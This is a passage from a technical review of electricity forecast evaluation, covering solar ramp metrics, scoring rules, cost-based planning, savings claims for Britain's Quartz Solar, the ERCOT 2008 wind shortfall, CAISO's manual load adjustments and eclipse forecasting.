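*SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) measured both average accuracy and the ability to predict ramps. It assembled more than six million sky and satellite images from 11 sites in seven countries, and tested three image-based neural networks on forecasts of sunlight 10 to 120 minutes ahead. The networks' median RMSE was roughly 10–20% lower than that of the baseline, which was persistence adjusted for the height of the sun, but they often caught fewer than 5% of the ramps.

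A ramp here is a change of more than 0.1 in the ratio of actual to clear-sky sunlight within five minutes. Between 10% and 24% of the test samples met this definition, depending on the site. A forecast caught a ramp if it showed the change in the same five minutes, in the same direction and within 30% of its true size. For example, if sunlight fell by 200 watts per square metre, the forecast had to show a fall of between 140 and 260.

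The networks missed ramps because they smoothed out the effect of passing clouds, as models trained to reduce average error tend to do. Persistence usually caught more ramps, but only because it repeats recent fluctuations, some of which happen to coincide with later ones. The ramp measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a forecast that constantly swings up and down can score well by luck.

The 5% figure is also harsh, because a forecast that shows the right fall five minutes late gets no credit. The figure matters most for single solar farms, such as those that submit five-minute forecasts in Australia. Britain's national solar output changes more smoothly, because a small cloud covers only a few of the country's panels. Nie and colleagues used models published up to 2023, so newer ones may do better.

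### How one error can look large or small

Suppose a national solar forecast has an MAE of 400 MW over 12 daylight hours, when output averages 4,000 MW, and is exactly right at night. With 17,200 MW of panels, its supplier could truthfully report any of these errors:

| Hours counted | Divided by | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Average output | 10% |
| Daylight | Capacity | 2.3% |
| All 24 hours | Capacity | 1.2% |

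Dividing forecast errors by capacity makes it easy to compare farms of different sizes. Dividing each error by the output at that moment is riskier, because a 10 MW error at dawn, when output is 10 MW, counts as 100%. The control room has to replace missing megawatts, so an operator should ask for the error in megawatts as well as any percentage.

Comparing a forecast with a baseline removes the effect of night hours if both are correct at night, because including those hours halves both errors and leaves their ratio unchanged. The choice of baseline then matters more. Suppose solar output at 10am is 4,000 MW, half the clear-sky level of 8,000 MW, and the clear-sky level at noon is 10,000 MW. Simple persistence predicts 4,000 MW for noon, while persistence adjusted for the clear-sky level predicts 5,000 MW. If a supplier predicts 5,300 MW and actual output is 5,500 MW, the supplier's error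 is 87% lower than that of simple persistence but only 60% lower than that of adjusted persistence. An operator replacing an existing forecast should use that forecast as the baseline to measure the gain from switching.

Results from one region may not carry over to another. In SolarBench, hour-ahead persistence forecasts had a relative error of 0.38 at Akwatia in Ghana and 0.19 at Nottingham in England. Measured against persistence, a model with the same relative error at both sites would look far more skilful at Akwatia.

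Targets can also mislead if they ignore the size of a miss. National Grid's *Electricity System Operator Forward Plan* (2018) set out a scheme that scored four demand forecasts a day, such as the evening peak, against monthly targets. Each target was 5% below the average error of the previous three years. In a 30-day month, with 120 forecasts, 56 to 64 within target counted as "on target", and 65 or more as "above target". A forecast that missed its target by 1 MW counted the same as one that missed by 3,000 MW.

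National Grid assumed that half of the errors would fall within the target. But a few large errors pull an average up, so more than half of errors are usually smaller than the average. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 55% fall within a target set 5% below their average size. A team that made no improvement would then expect about 66 successes in a 30-day month, enough for the top rating.

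### Scores that reward honest probabilities

With probabilistic forecasts, the choice of score affects consistency as well. Suppose a forecaster believes that there is a 30% chance of a steep fall in wind. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the fall happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 30% gives an expected penalty of:

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

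Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the operator scores the forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by being honest. If the operator used the absolute gap instead, stating 30% would give 0.42 and stating 0% would still give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by hiding the risk. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can't improve their expected result by misstating their beliefs. The squared gap is proper, as are the quantile loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

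The operator should judge a forecast range by its width as well as its coverage, which is how often the outturn falls inside it. A supplier could achieve 80% coverage by giving the same wide range every day, based on past records. Among forecasts with the correct coverage, the one with the narrowest ranges is usually the most useful. As with reserve, the operator should also check coverage separately for calm and stormy days.

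Ranges for separate hours also don't show whether a shortfall at 3pm is likely to continue at 4pm. This matters for storage. *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026) points out that using a battery now changes how much energy it has later, and that error measures that treat each moment separately don't capture this. A battery emptied at noon to cover a dip that never came can't supply power in the evening. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several values at once, can test whether a set of forecast scenarios links the hours correctly.

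Zack cites a trading game as evidence that probabilistic forecasts have value as well as quality. Players sold wind power when high winds might shut the turbines down, and most did better with a probabilistic forecast than with three separate point forecasts. The game measured decisions rather than errors, but it is weak evidence about a busy control room.

### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

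Suppose that being one megawatt short for an hour costs £180, and having one megawatt spare costs £20. Planning for one more megawatt saves £180 if demand exceeds the plan and wastes £20 if it doesn't. It is worth adding megawatts until the chance p that demand exceeds the plan satisfies:

180 × p = 20 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 10%, so the best value to plan on is the 90% quantile, since 180 ÷ (180 + 20) = 90%. If the forecast of net demand is 15,000 MW and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the two plans compare as follows.

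| Plan | Mean absolute error | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 MW (the forecast) | 798 MW | £79,800 |
| 16,280 MW (90% quantile) | 1,376 MW | £35,100 |

Planning on the quantile cuts the cost by 56% but raises the mean absolute error (MAE) by 72%, so an operator that chose the forecast with the lower MAE would pay more.

For wind and solar output, the cautious plan instead uses a low quantile. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) schedules the forecast average minus one standard deviation. With normally distributed errors, this is the 16% quantile, which would be the best choice if a shortage cost about 5.3 times as much as a surplus.

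Real costs vary, unlike the fixed figures of £180 and £20. The cost of a missing megawatt depends on which plants are running, and it jumps when cheap reserve runs out. It is therefore better to keep the forecast as a best estimate and add the margin in the schedule, where staff can change it as costs change.

### What an error costs

An analyst can measure the cost of a forecast error by running the scheduling model twice. The first run schedules power plants using the forecast, then corrects the schedule with whatever is still available once the outcome is known. The second run uses the actual outcome from the start. The difference in cost between the two runs is called regret.

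For example, an hour's demand is forecast at 20,000 MW, but actual demand is 21,000 MW. With an accurate forecast, the operator would have supplied the extra 1,000 MW from plant costing £60 per megawatt-hour, or £60,000. Because of the error, it has to use faster plant at £90 per megawatt-hour, which costs £90,000. The error therefore costs £30,000.

A simpler method compares the cost of meeting the forecast with the cost of meeting the outturn. In the example, the difference is £60,000, which the extra power would have cost even with a perfect forecast. Control REACT, a British project described on the Smarter Networks Portal, tried a version of this method. Using records from November 2020, the Smith Institute ran the operator's dispatch model once with forecast data and once with measured data. When the control room needed more generation but the forecast amount was wrong, the marginal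 cost was typically £60 per megawatt-hour. When it needed less generation, the figure was under £30. For forecasts made 15 minutes ahead, these two situations accounted for 38% and 41% of periods.

The project concluded that the method added little to these marginal costs and was a poor proxy for the true cost of errors. Part of that cost comes in later half-hours, for example when a unit started for an earlier shortage has to keep running. The project proposed a way to estimate the cost during live operation instead, but did not put it into use.

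A wind study funded by ARENA modelled the Australian market with current short-term wind forecast errors, with errors twice and half as large, and with none. Larger errors led the model to schedule more thermal plant and storage, which left less room for wind. Costs, prices, hours of unmet demand and the risk of losing control of frequency all rose, and emissions rose slightly. The summary does not give dollar figures for these effects.

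Meridian Energy Australia, which worked on the study with the University of Melbourne, concluded that the main effect was on generators' finances, according to ARENA. Wind farms lost revenue through curtailment, while thermal plants and storage earned more. Some of this money moves from one company to another and is not a cost to the system. An operator deciding whether to buy a better forecast should count the fuel, start-ups and shortages it avoids, and leave out these transfers. Halving every error is also a convenient assumption, because a new model may improve forecasts for ordinary days but not for the storms that cause most of the cost.

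### Training a forecast on cost

If cost matters more than accuracy, a developer can train the forecasting model on cost directly, which researchers call decision-focused learning. The model makes a forecast, an optimiser uses it to schedule power plants, and a simulation calculates what that schedule costs under the actual outcome. Training then adjusts the model to reduce that cost instead of the forecast error.

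*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) tests the method on a microgrid, a small local power system, with a battery and solar panels. Training both the demand and solar forecasts to minimize cost instead of squared error reduced total cost by €71.40, or 3.78%. Regret, the extra cost relative to scheduling with perfect foresight, fell by just over half, from 7.53% to 3.46%. Training only the solar forecast this way, with demand known in advance, saved 3.01%, and training only the demand forecast, with solar output known, saved 3.16%.

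The cost-trained models almost eliminated load shedding (cutting off customers). The paper suggests that the demand model learned to avoid underestimates because they were expensive. This is similar to planning on a high quantile of demand, so an ordinary forecast with a suitable margin might achieve much of the same saving. A comparison with squared-error models can't separate the benefit of cost training from the benefit of such a margin.

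The evidence also comes from small systems. Much of the earlier work reviewed in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) used standard test networks with 6 or 14 nodes, or no network at all. A national operator has to deal with hundreds of plants and changing rules. A model trained on last year's costs may also need retraining when fuel prices change.

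Training a forecast model to minimize cost can also sacrifice consistency. If it produces a deliberately high demand forecast and the reserve team adds its usual margin, the margin is counted twice. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence* tests a compromise, training on a weighted sum of cost and the energy score. An operator could also put an accurate probabilistic forecast into its scheduling software and account for costs there.

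### Auditing Britain's solar savings

The savings claimed for Quartz Solar concern its value in operation, and they rest on very different assumptions. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's close-down report, contains two of these claims.

| Source | Claimed saving a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NESO | "Up to" £30 million | Up to 96 MW less reserve in each half-hour |
| Open Climate Fix | "At least" £30 million | Lower imbalance costs, with no method stated |
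| NESO | Over £40 million | 8% lower demand forecast error, and a rule of thumb from 2018 |

NESO's report gives £30 million as a maximum, while Open Climate Fix's announcement gives it as a minimum. The announcement attributes the figure to imbalance costs, but NESO and pv magazine both link it to buying less reserve. The two figures probably have the same origin, in which case "up to" is the correct wording.

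NESO's £30 million figure implies that each megawatt of reserve costs about £36 an hour, since 96 MW over the 8,760 hours in a year is about 841,000 megawatt-hours. The figure also depends on the control room being able to give up the full 96 MW without taking more risk, but in the input-swap experiments a similar saving came only with more frequent shortfalls.

Open Climate Fix's carbon figure of 300,000 tonnes a year is harder to accept. Dividing it by the same 841,000 megawatt-hours gives 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the emissions rate of an efficient gas plant. If the company calculated the figure this way, it treated each megawatt of reserve avoided as a megawatt of gas generation avoided. That is reasonable when gas plants kept running for reserve displace wind or solar, but when they displace other gas plants, avoiding the reserve saves only the fuel they waste by running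 below full output.

The £40 million estimate depends on one sentence in National Grid's 2018 plan, which says that a lasting 10 MW cut in daily demand forecast error "could" save £20 million a year. That is £228 per megawatt-hour of error, several times the marginal costs that Control REACT found, although the two figures measure different things. By the plan's rule, an 8% cut in the 609 MW average demand error that Porter found, or 49 MW, would be worth about £97 million. NESO's £40 million corresponds to a cut of only 20 MW.

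The more serious problem is that the saving depends on Quartz improving the demand forecast that NESO publishes to the market, especially the day-ahead one, and it is not clear that Quartz does so. National Grid argued that a better published forecast would help companies balance their own positions before real time, leaving the control room with less to correct. A solar forecast shown only in the control room can't help companies do this.

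The cost of an error also depends on what traders do after the forecast appears. In a study of the electricity market in 2030, NESO models cases in which traders correct all, half or none of the imbalance caused by errors in wind, solar and demand forecasts. If traders already correct half of it, a better forecast saves the control room less. Adding the £30 million and £40 million would probably count some of the benefit twice, because a more accurate demand forecast is also one of the reasons for holding less reserve.

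Earlier and later estimates differ widely. When National Grid ESO still ran the system, Utility Week reported an estimate of £2 million to £10 million a year from Jack Kelly, a co-founder of Open Climate Fix. pv magazine reports a possible £150 million a year in 2035 if Britain meets its solar targets. Growth in solar capacity and higher power prices could explain part of the increase, but neither estimate comes with a calculation that an outsider could check.

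Nobody has published an observed saving. NESO concluded that the project had met its "key success criteria", but it reported only estimates, although the original plan called for measuring the change in costs. The benefits field in the project's Smarter Networks Portal entry reads "Not required". Any reserve saving also had to wait for the new reserve tool's shadow run, which could last up to a year, according to NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*.

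Comparing balancing costs before and after Quartz would not reliably show whether it saved money. A saving of £30 million a year is about £82,000 a day. If daily balancing costs vary with a standard deviation of £3 million, an analyst would need roughly 29 years of data with each forecast to distinguish the saving from chance. Running the scheduling model on the same days with both forecasts would remove most of that variation. If the daily difference between the two runs had a standard deviation of £300,000, about 54 independent days would be enough, though NESO should spread them over a year to cover every season. NESO would also need to store the control-room data during the comparison, because the Control REACT team found that extracting old records was slow and partly manual.

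## When operators accept, adjust or override a forecast

### The forecast missing from the Texas control room

On the evening of 26 February 2008, ERCOT ran short of power. A forecast had predicted the fall in wind output but had not reached the control room. Ela and Kirby (2008) report in *ERCOT Event on February 26, 2008* that wind output fell from 2,000 MW at 3pm to 360 MW at 6:30pm. Demand began its evening rise at 5:10pm, 25 minutes earlier than the short-term forecast had predicted, and grew by 3,800 MW in 90 minutes. A conventional unit producing 150 MW also failed.

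By 6:41pm frequency, normally 60 hertz, had dropped to 59.85, and ERCOT declared an emergency. At 6:49pm it told large consumers, which it pays to be on call, to reduce their use. They cut about 1,100 MW within ten minutes, and nobody lost power involuntarily.

ERCOT's planning tools took their wind figures from the companies that schedule generators. For the hour ending at 7pm, those companies' day-ahead plans included 1,294 MW of wind. ERCOT (2008) reported that the wind farms were producing about 335 MW when it declared the emergency. The companies updated their plans an hour ahead, but the updates still showed far too much wind. ERCOT's hourly study of whether it would have enough capacity did not detect the shortage because it used the same plans.

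The day before, planned generation had exceeded forecast demand by 1,400 MW, so ERCOT saw no reason to buy more. With 335 MW of wind instead of 1,294 MW, the surplus would have been about 440 MW. Exports that nobody had scheduled the day before came to 600 MW, more than that surplus would have covered.

A forecasting company was supplying ERCOT with a wind forecast for a new market system that was not yet running, and ERCOT had not connected the forecast to the existing system. Fairley writes in *Anticipating Wind Power's Uncontrollable Ebbs and Flows* that the company prepared its forecast on 25 February under a pilot project and that the operators never saw it. ERCOT's *February 26, 2008 EECP Step 2 Report* (2008) confirms that they had "no prior indication" of the shortage in time to arrange more capacity.

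The accuracy of the forecast is less certain. ERCOT's incident report says it predicted wind output "with good fidelity", and Ela and Kirby call it very accurate, but both judgements rest on the same ERCOT graph. The graph shows a deliberately cautious forecast, the 20% quantile, which output should exceed 80% of the time. Such a forecast will tend to look accurate when the wind drops. At 4pm, actual output was still almost 300 MW higher than the forecast for that hour.

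Ela and Kirby's timeline also seems to contradict their praise. In it, the fall in wind began two hours earlier than "forecast the day ahead" and was faster, at 8 MW a minute instead of 5. The "forecast" here probably refers to the generators' plans. A fall from 2,000 MW starting at 5pm at 5 MW a minute would have left 1,550 MW at 6:30pm, much closer to the 1,294 MW in the plans than to the actual 360 MW.

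Wind was only part of the problem. Fairley reports that in the 40 minutes before the emergency, conventional plants produced 350 MW less than promised and wind farms only 80 MW less than planned, while demand rose 1,185 MW more than ERCOT forecast. The wind figure is small probably because most of that shortfall had developed earlier in the afternoon.

ERCOT's short-term demand forecast followed the previous day's pattern and was more than 1,000 MW too low when demand rose early. The day-ahead forecast for the hour ending at 7pm was 1,091 MW too high on average. The day-ahead forecast was therefore safer to rely on that evening, although engineers would normally prefer the newer short-term one.

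The staff could also have compared the generators' plans with live output. If wind fell at a steady rate, the farms were producing about 750 MW at 5:40pm. A forecast that output would stay at that level would have been about 415 MW too high an hour later, while the day-ahead plans were 959 MW too high. Ela and Kirby note that such a check costs almost nothing but works less well during ramps.

In February 2008, the control room accepted a bad forecast because its tools contained nothing to contradict it. ERCOT's *February 2008 Grid Operations* (2008) records that, in response, staff had begun manually entering the wind forecast into the studies that decide which plants to start. A centralised wind forecast followed in 2009, according to Mago.

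### What operators said about wind forecasts

Jones surveyed other control rooms about their use of wind forecasts and published the results in 2011. Roughly half of the more than 60 companies he approached replied. Their grids had 141 GW of wind capacity, or 72% of the world's total.

Of those who replied, 94% said that integrating a large amount of wind would depend mostly on accurate forecasts, but only about 55% had built forecasts into their software or procedures for managing congested power lines. Jones reports only that at least a quarter had done the same for starting plants, dispatch and reserves. At the remaining companies, a wind forecast could affect these decisions only if someone looked it up and acted on it.

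Operators were most concerned about forecast error, and they rated more accurate forecasts among the three most valuable changes, along with more flexible power stations and more transmission lines. They also rated ramp forecasts and ensemble forecasts highly, which suggests that many wanted warnings when a single-value forecast might be unreliable, as well as a lower average error.

Jones recommended showing actual wind output beside the forecast, which would have helped ERCOT's staff in 2008. By the time of the survey, ERCOT had a system that warned of large ramps, and Jones listed it among the nine best tools he found. He also advised operators to involve dispatchers early, because some dispatchers found working with wind a difficult cultural change.

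Jones's employer, Alstom Grid, had a commercial interest that may have biased the survey. It sold control-room software and shared the cost of the project, which also found that 94% of respondents thought wind integration depended on control-room tools. Companies answered on behalf of their dispatchers, whose views may have differed.

Porter and Rogers's interviews, published a year later, add one example of limited trust in forecasts: Xcel relied on persistence for the next 15 minutes. Both surveys are too old to show how far dispatchers trust today's machine-learning forecasts.

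### California's changes to the demand forecast

California offers better evidence of what control-room staff do, because CAISO records how much they change the demand forecast. CAISO runs markets an hour, 15 minutes and five minutes ahead. Before each one, staff can raise or lower the demand figure that the software uses, which CAISO calls load conformance. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (January 2026) described it as "a ubiquitous practice".

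The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by CAISO's market monitoring department, reports a large increase in these adjustments in 2017. The table combines the report's figures with later ones from CAISO, all for upward adjustments.

| Period | Time of day | Market | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Evening peak | Hour-ahead and 15-minute | Up to about 1,800 MW |
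| 2025 | Evening peak | Hour-ahead and 15-minute | Up to about 1,400 MW |
| 2025 | 6pm to 7pm | Five-minute | About 430 MW |
| 2025 | Morning | Hour-ahead and 15-minute | Up to about 770 MW |
| January and February 2026 | Peak hours | Hour-ahead | 50 MW |

The evening changes were shrinking before 2026, but the morning changes had grown from a maximum of about 70 MW in 2024. In 2025, CAISO's changes in the 15-minute market were unusually large and frequent compared with those of other areas in the western real-time market.

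The monitoring department says staff make the adjustments mainly to correct for inaccuracies in the models, including when generators don't follow their instructions, and to create spare capacity that can raise its output quickly. Individual adjustments can be much larger than the averages. Most midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more came on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low and generators were deviating from their schedules. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heatwave in late May.

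Staff could raise a demand forecast even if they fully believed it, to have more flexibility. Suppose the forecast is 30,000 MW at 6:30pm. With the average changes for 2025, the 15-minute market would arrange supply for 31,400 MW and the five-minute market for only 30,430 MW. The other 970 MW would be available to increase output if solar output fell faster than expected.

If staff had expected demand to be 1,400 MW higher than forecast, they would have had reason to enter the full amount in both markets. The difference between the amounts they entered therefore suggests that about 70% of the average evening change was a safety margin. The other 430 MW may have been a correction to the forecast, though it could have included some margin too.

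Staff may have added this margin because the market's own allowance for uncertainty was too small. In 2025, the requirement for CAISO's flexible ramping product covered a smaller share of actual forecast errors than its 97.5% target. A manual margin can make up the difference, but it also makes it hard to tell a forecast error from a decision to hold more capacity.

The practice also affects prices. Meeting an extra 1,400 MW of demand in the 15-minute market requires more expensive plants, but most of that demand is gone by the time the five-minute market runs. The monitoring department found that this contributed to higher evening prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market.

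### A winter with almost no adjustments

CAISO ran a pilot from late December 2025 to early March 2026 to remove the causes of these adjustments. The April edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reported that staff changed the hour-ahead demand figure by an average of 50 MW in peak hours in January and February, compared with 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. They made adjustments 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February.

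Power flows scheduled in the 15-minute market matched those in the five-minute market more closely than before. CAISO described the winter as relatively quiet, despite a January storm that raised gas prices. These results cast doubt on the need for 1,400 MW of extra demand on an ordinary winter evening.

But the comparison with the previous winter doesn't isolate the effect of removing the margin. CAISO reported that in most five-minute intervals, more generation was available to change its output than a year earlier. Removing a large margin should have reduced that amount, so something else must also have changed. New batteries are a likely explanation. Across the western market, average evening battery output had already peaked at about 9,100 MW in 2025, compared with 5,700 MW in 2024.

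The pilot also ended before summer, when demand is higher and heatwaves strain the grid more. A better trial would allow adjustments in alternate weeks throughout the year and compare shortages, costs and unused capacity between the two sets of weeks. In August 2026, CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) Performance* (2026) recorded a request from TEA, a market participant, for analysis of what drives the real-time adjustments and how they affect the market.

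### Day-ahead changes with fixed levels

CAISO also adjusts its day-ahead demand forecast, but in a more structured way. After the day-ahead market runs, CAISO checks whether the scheduled plants can meet its own forecast. In 2025 it could raise that forecast by a chosen percentile of the uncertainty in net demand.

| Percentile added to the forecast | Share of days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
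| 50th | 33% |
| 75th | 11% |
| 97.5th | 4% |

Adding the 50th percentile corrects for the usual error, while adding the 97.5th protects against unusually large ones. Because staff choose from a few defined levels, an analyst can later check whether each level covered as many errors as it should have. This check is much harder when an engineer enters 1,400 MW without recording how much of it is a correction.

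CAISO paid $47.4 million in 2025 to plants whose market income did not cover the costs of being scheduled at this stage, 72% more than in 2024. The increase can't be attributed to manual forecast changes alone, because the process also schedules plants on days when nobody edits the forecast.

Since May 2026, the day-ahead market has bought a new product called imbalance reserve to cover the same uncertainty. CAISO now has written conditions for changing the forecast manually, which take account of the reserve already bought. The July edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports that staff raised the forecast for 19 hours over two days in June, by at most 810 MW. Manual changes have become rarer, but these figures don't show whether the changed forecasts were closer to actual demand.

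### Why a forecasting game differs from a shift

Most players in the IEA Wind trading game that Zack cites made good use of a probabilistic forecast, which is more encouraging about human judgement. But engineers have to do more than use the information they are given.

A player knows that each round contains a decision about wind, but an engineer first has to notice that the wind forecast matters, perhaps while a power station is failing and a neighbouring operator is on the phone. In Texas, staff were calling generators for more power and arranging emergency imports while managing reserves and frequency.

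Players also get clearer feedback, because their score shows when they have been too cautious as well as too bold. An engineer who adds 1,400 MW to the demand forecast and has a quiet evening can't easily tell whether the extra capacity was necessary. A shortage is obvious and may lead to an investigation, so staff have good reason to keep adding a margin even if it is rarely needed.

### Testing whether an adjustment helped

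An operator can check whether its staff improve a forecast by saving the model's forecast and the staff's adjusted version before the outcome is known, then comparing their errors over the same hours. Suppose it does this for 100 evening peaks. On 90 ordinary evenings, the model is 150 MW too high half the time and 150 MW too low the other half, and staff add 200 MW on each of them. On the ten unusual evenings, the model is 2,000 MW too low and staff add 1,500 MW.

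The small edits change ordinary errors of +150 and −150 MW to +350 and +50 MW, so the average size of the error rises from 150 to 200 MW. The large edits cut the error on unusual evenings from 2,000 to 500 MW. The table gives the results for all 100 evenings.

| Policy | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 335 MW | 648 MW |
| All edits | 230 MW | 285 MW |
| Large edits only | 185 MW | 213 MW |

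The staff's edits reduced the MAE by 31% overall, but 90 of the 100 edits came from a habit that did more harm than good. Without that habit, the MAE would have fallen by 45%. If the operator looked only at the overall result, it would miss this problem and conclude that its staff should carry on as before. Counting successes would also hide the problem, since 55 of the 100 edits brought the forecast closer to the outcome. The operator should therefore score small and large edits separately, and do the same for upward and downward edits.

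Comparing the evenings that staff edited with those they left alone can make helpful edits look harmful when staff intervene on the hardest evenings. If staff made only the ten large edits, the MAE would be 500 MW on the edited evenings and 150 MW on the others, even though each edit removed 1,500 MW of error.

A few successful edits may also be luck. If each edit had an even chance of helping or hurting, at least eight in a set of ten would help about 5% of the time. Ten edits made during one heatwave are weaker evidence than ten made on separate occasions, because they may all depend on the same judgement about the weather. An operator may need several years of records to judge its largest edits.

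Measured demand or generation may need correcting before an analyst scores a forecast against it. On 26 February 2008, large consumers cut their demand by about 1,100 MW because ERCOT told them to. An analyst scoring the demand forecast for that evening should add this amount back to measured demand, or a forecast that correctly predicted high demand would look too high. Measured wind and solar output needs a similar correction when the operator has curtailed it.

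This test doesn't suit an adjustment made to gain flexibility. Adding 1,400 MW to an accurate forecast creates a 1,400 MW error by design. For these adjustments, the operator should record how often it used the extra capacity, how much that capacity cost, and whether reserves would have been sufficient without it. If one adjustment both corrects the forecast and adds a margin, staff should record the two amounts separately.

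### When an override is justified

An engineer has good reason to change a forecast after learning something the model was not given. The change should be as large as the new information warrants and last only until the model receives that information. The table shows four examples.

| What the engineer knows | Does the model have it? | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Ice has stopped 300 MW of wind turbines, but the data feed shows them running | No | Correct the number of available turbines |
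| Tomorrow will be very hot | Yes, from the weather forecast | Leave the demand forecast alone |
| The latest weather forecast is 2°C hotter than the one the model used | Not until its next run | Adjust demand until then |
| Solar output could fade faster than expected | Partly, if it predicts a range | Hold more flexible capacity |

Suppose the temperature forecast rises by 2 degrees after the model has run, and each extra degree adds 100 MW of demand. The engineer should add 200 MW to the demand forecast. When the model runs again with the new temperatures, its output will include that increase, and a manual change left in place would make the forecast 200 MW too high. Every adjustment therefore needs an expiry time. An engineer who raises the forecast simply because the day will be hot also counts the heat twice, since the forecast already includes its effect.

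Correcting an input is usually better than changing the final forecast. If the engineer marks the 300 MW of frozen turbines as unavailable, the model can calculate how much output is lost at each wind speed. Subtracting 300 MW from every hour would remove too much in light winds, when those turbines would have produced only part of their capacity. After the emergency in Texas, ERCOT's staff similarly entered a better wind forecast into the planning studies instead of guessing how much extra generation to buy.

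An engineer may also know that a model is likely to fail, for example because today's weather is outside the range of its training data. This alone doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low, so it is a reason to hold more reserve, not to adjust the forecast.

Staff who feel that a forecast is wrong but can't say why have reason to check the data feeds and compare other forecasts before changing it. Experienced engineers may notice a real pattern before they can explain it, so a grid operator shouldn't ban changes based only on a hunch. It can ask staff to record them as judgement calls and score them separately from changes based on new information. If the judgement calls reduce errors over several seasons, forecasters can look for the pattern behind them and add it to the model.

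## Solar and wind forecasts on unusual days

A solar eclipse is the clearest example of staff having information that a forecasting model lacks. Astronomers publish eclipse times years ahead, but an ordinary solar model has no input for the moon's position. Smoke, snow, ice and storms are harder to handle because nobody can predict their timing as precisely.

### Why an eclipse needs its own correction

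A solar model learns how output varies with the sun's height, cloud cover, temperature and recent readings. Five years of training data contain about 1,800 days, and perhaps one or two include a partial eclipse. Unless the weather model reduces its forecast of sunlight for the eclipse, the solar forecast will show the output of a normal day.

The basic correction for a solar eclipse multiplies the forecast by the share of the sun that remains uncovered. If the panels would normally produce 10,000 MW and the moon covers half the sun, the corrected forecast is 5,000 MW.

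A nowcast needs more care because live readings already reflect part of the eclipse. Suppose the moon now covers 40% of the sun and will cover 50% in 15 minutes. The panels are producing 6,000 MW, and the nowcast projects the same output 15 minutes ahead. Multiplying 6,000 MW by 0.5 gives 3,000 MW, which counts the current 40% coverage twice. The forecaster should first divide the live reading by 0.6 to recover the normal 10,000 MW, then multiply by 0.5 to get 5,000 MW. Eclipse readings also need a flag in the archive, as curtailed readings do, so that the model isn't later trained on them as if cloud had caused the drop in output.

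### California on 8 April 2024

During the eclipse of 8 April 2024, the moon covered 34–58% of the sun across CAISO's area in California. CAISO's *April 2024 Solar Eclipse Report* (2024) compares a preliminary forecast for large solar farms with their actual output. With each region taken at its own deepest point, the forecast totalled 7,095 MW and actual output totalled 8,002 MW, so the forecast was 907 MW, or 11%, too low.

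CAISO based its forecast on output from 8 April 2023, which it had taken to be a clear day, then scaled that output up for new solar farms and reduced it for the eclipse. It later found that the 2023 day had some high cloud, and the scaling had enlarged the resulting error. Cloud on the day of the eclipse doesn't explain the error, because most regions had clear skies.

CAISO's capacity figures were also out of date. Developers had added more than 500 MW of solar since CAISO made the forecast in January. The forecast assumed that farms would produce about 39% of capacity at the deepest point, so 500 MW of new panels would account for roughly 200 MW of the error. Curtailment added uncertainty, because CAISO had to estimate what the farms could have produced without it. The error came from the data behind a hand-built correction, and there is no sign that a learned model contributed.

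CAISO judged that its market forecasts for the eclipse, from the day ahead to five minutes ahead, performed well. It normally uses a ten-minute persistence forecast for five-minute dispatch, but for solar it replaced this with outside suppliers' forecasts from 10pm the night before the eclipse until 3pm on the day. As the sun returned, solar farms' potential output rose by an average of 115 MW a minute, so a persistence forecast would have been about 1,150 MW too low after ten minutes. The suppliers' five-minute forecasts were slightly too high as the eclipse began but more accurate as it ended.

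The sun's return was harder to manage than its disappearance. Net demand rose by 4,553 MW in 55 minutes, then fell by 9,319 MW in an hour, partly because solar output normally rises at that time of the morning. CAISO had bought extra regulation, charged batteries beforehand and scheduled more capacity the day before. It also curtailed about 5,600 MW of solar during the recovery, which limited the average rise in actual output to 50 MW a minute.

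After the eclipse, an outside supplier's hour-ahead forecast of rooftop solar showed a dip that did not happen. Many of the areas that CAISO forecasts for used demand models that add 1 MW of demand for every megawatt of rooftop solar lost from the forecast, so their demand forecasts were too high until the solar forecast recovered. CAISO had not found the cause when it published its report. The supplier's model may have carried eclipse readings forward into the afternoon, but a data fault could have produced the same dip.

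### Texas, New England and Spain

Texas lost far more solar output than California relative to the size of its solar fleet, because the path of totality crossed Texas. In its notice *April 8th, 2024 Total Solar Eclipse*, ERCOT (2024) told market participants that its solar forecasts would include the eclipse from 1 April, a week before it happened. In a second notice, ERCOT asked them to adjust their operating plans as needed. Aniti, McGrath and Peterson (2024) report in *Natural gas filled in most of the drop in solar generation* that solar output fell by about 8.9 GW.

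That figure measures the eclipse's effect, not the forecast error. ASME's *Noticeable Eclipse Impact on Electricity Sector* reports that ERCOT wasn't counting on solar that day because partial cloud was forecast, and that gas plants covered the gap. These accounts don't give the solar forecast in megawatts, so readers can't judge its accuracy from them.

The forecast error in New England came from the weather. Solcast (2024), a forecasting company reviewing its own work, found that there was less cloud than expected before the eclipse peaked. Solar output was close to the 90% quantile of the forecast. The eclipse correction may have been exactly right, since the extra sunshine alone would have pushed output towards the top of the range.

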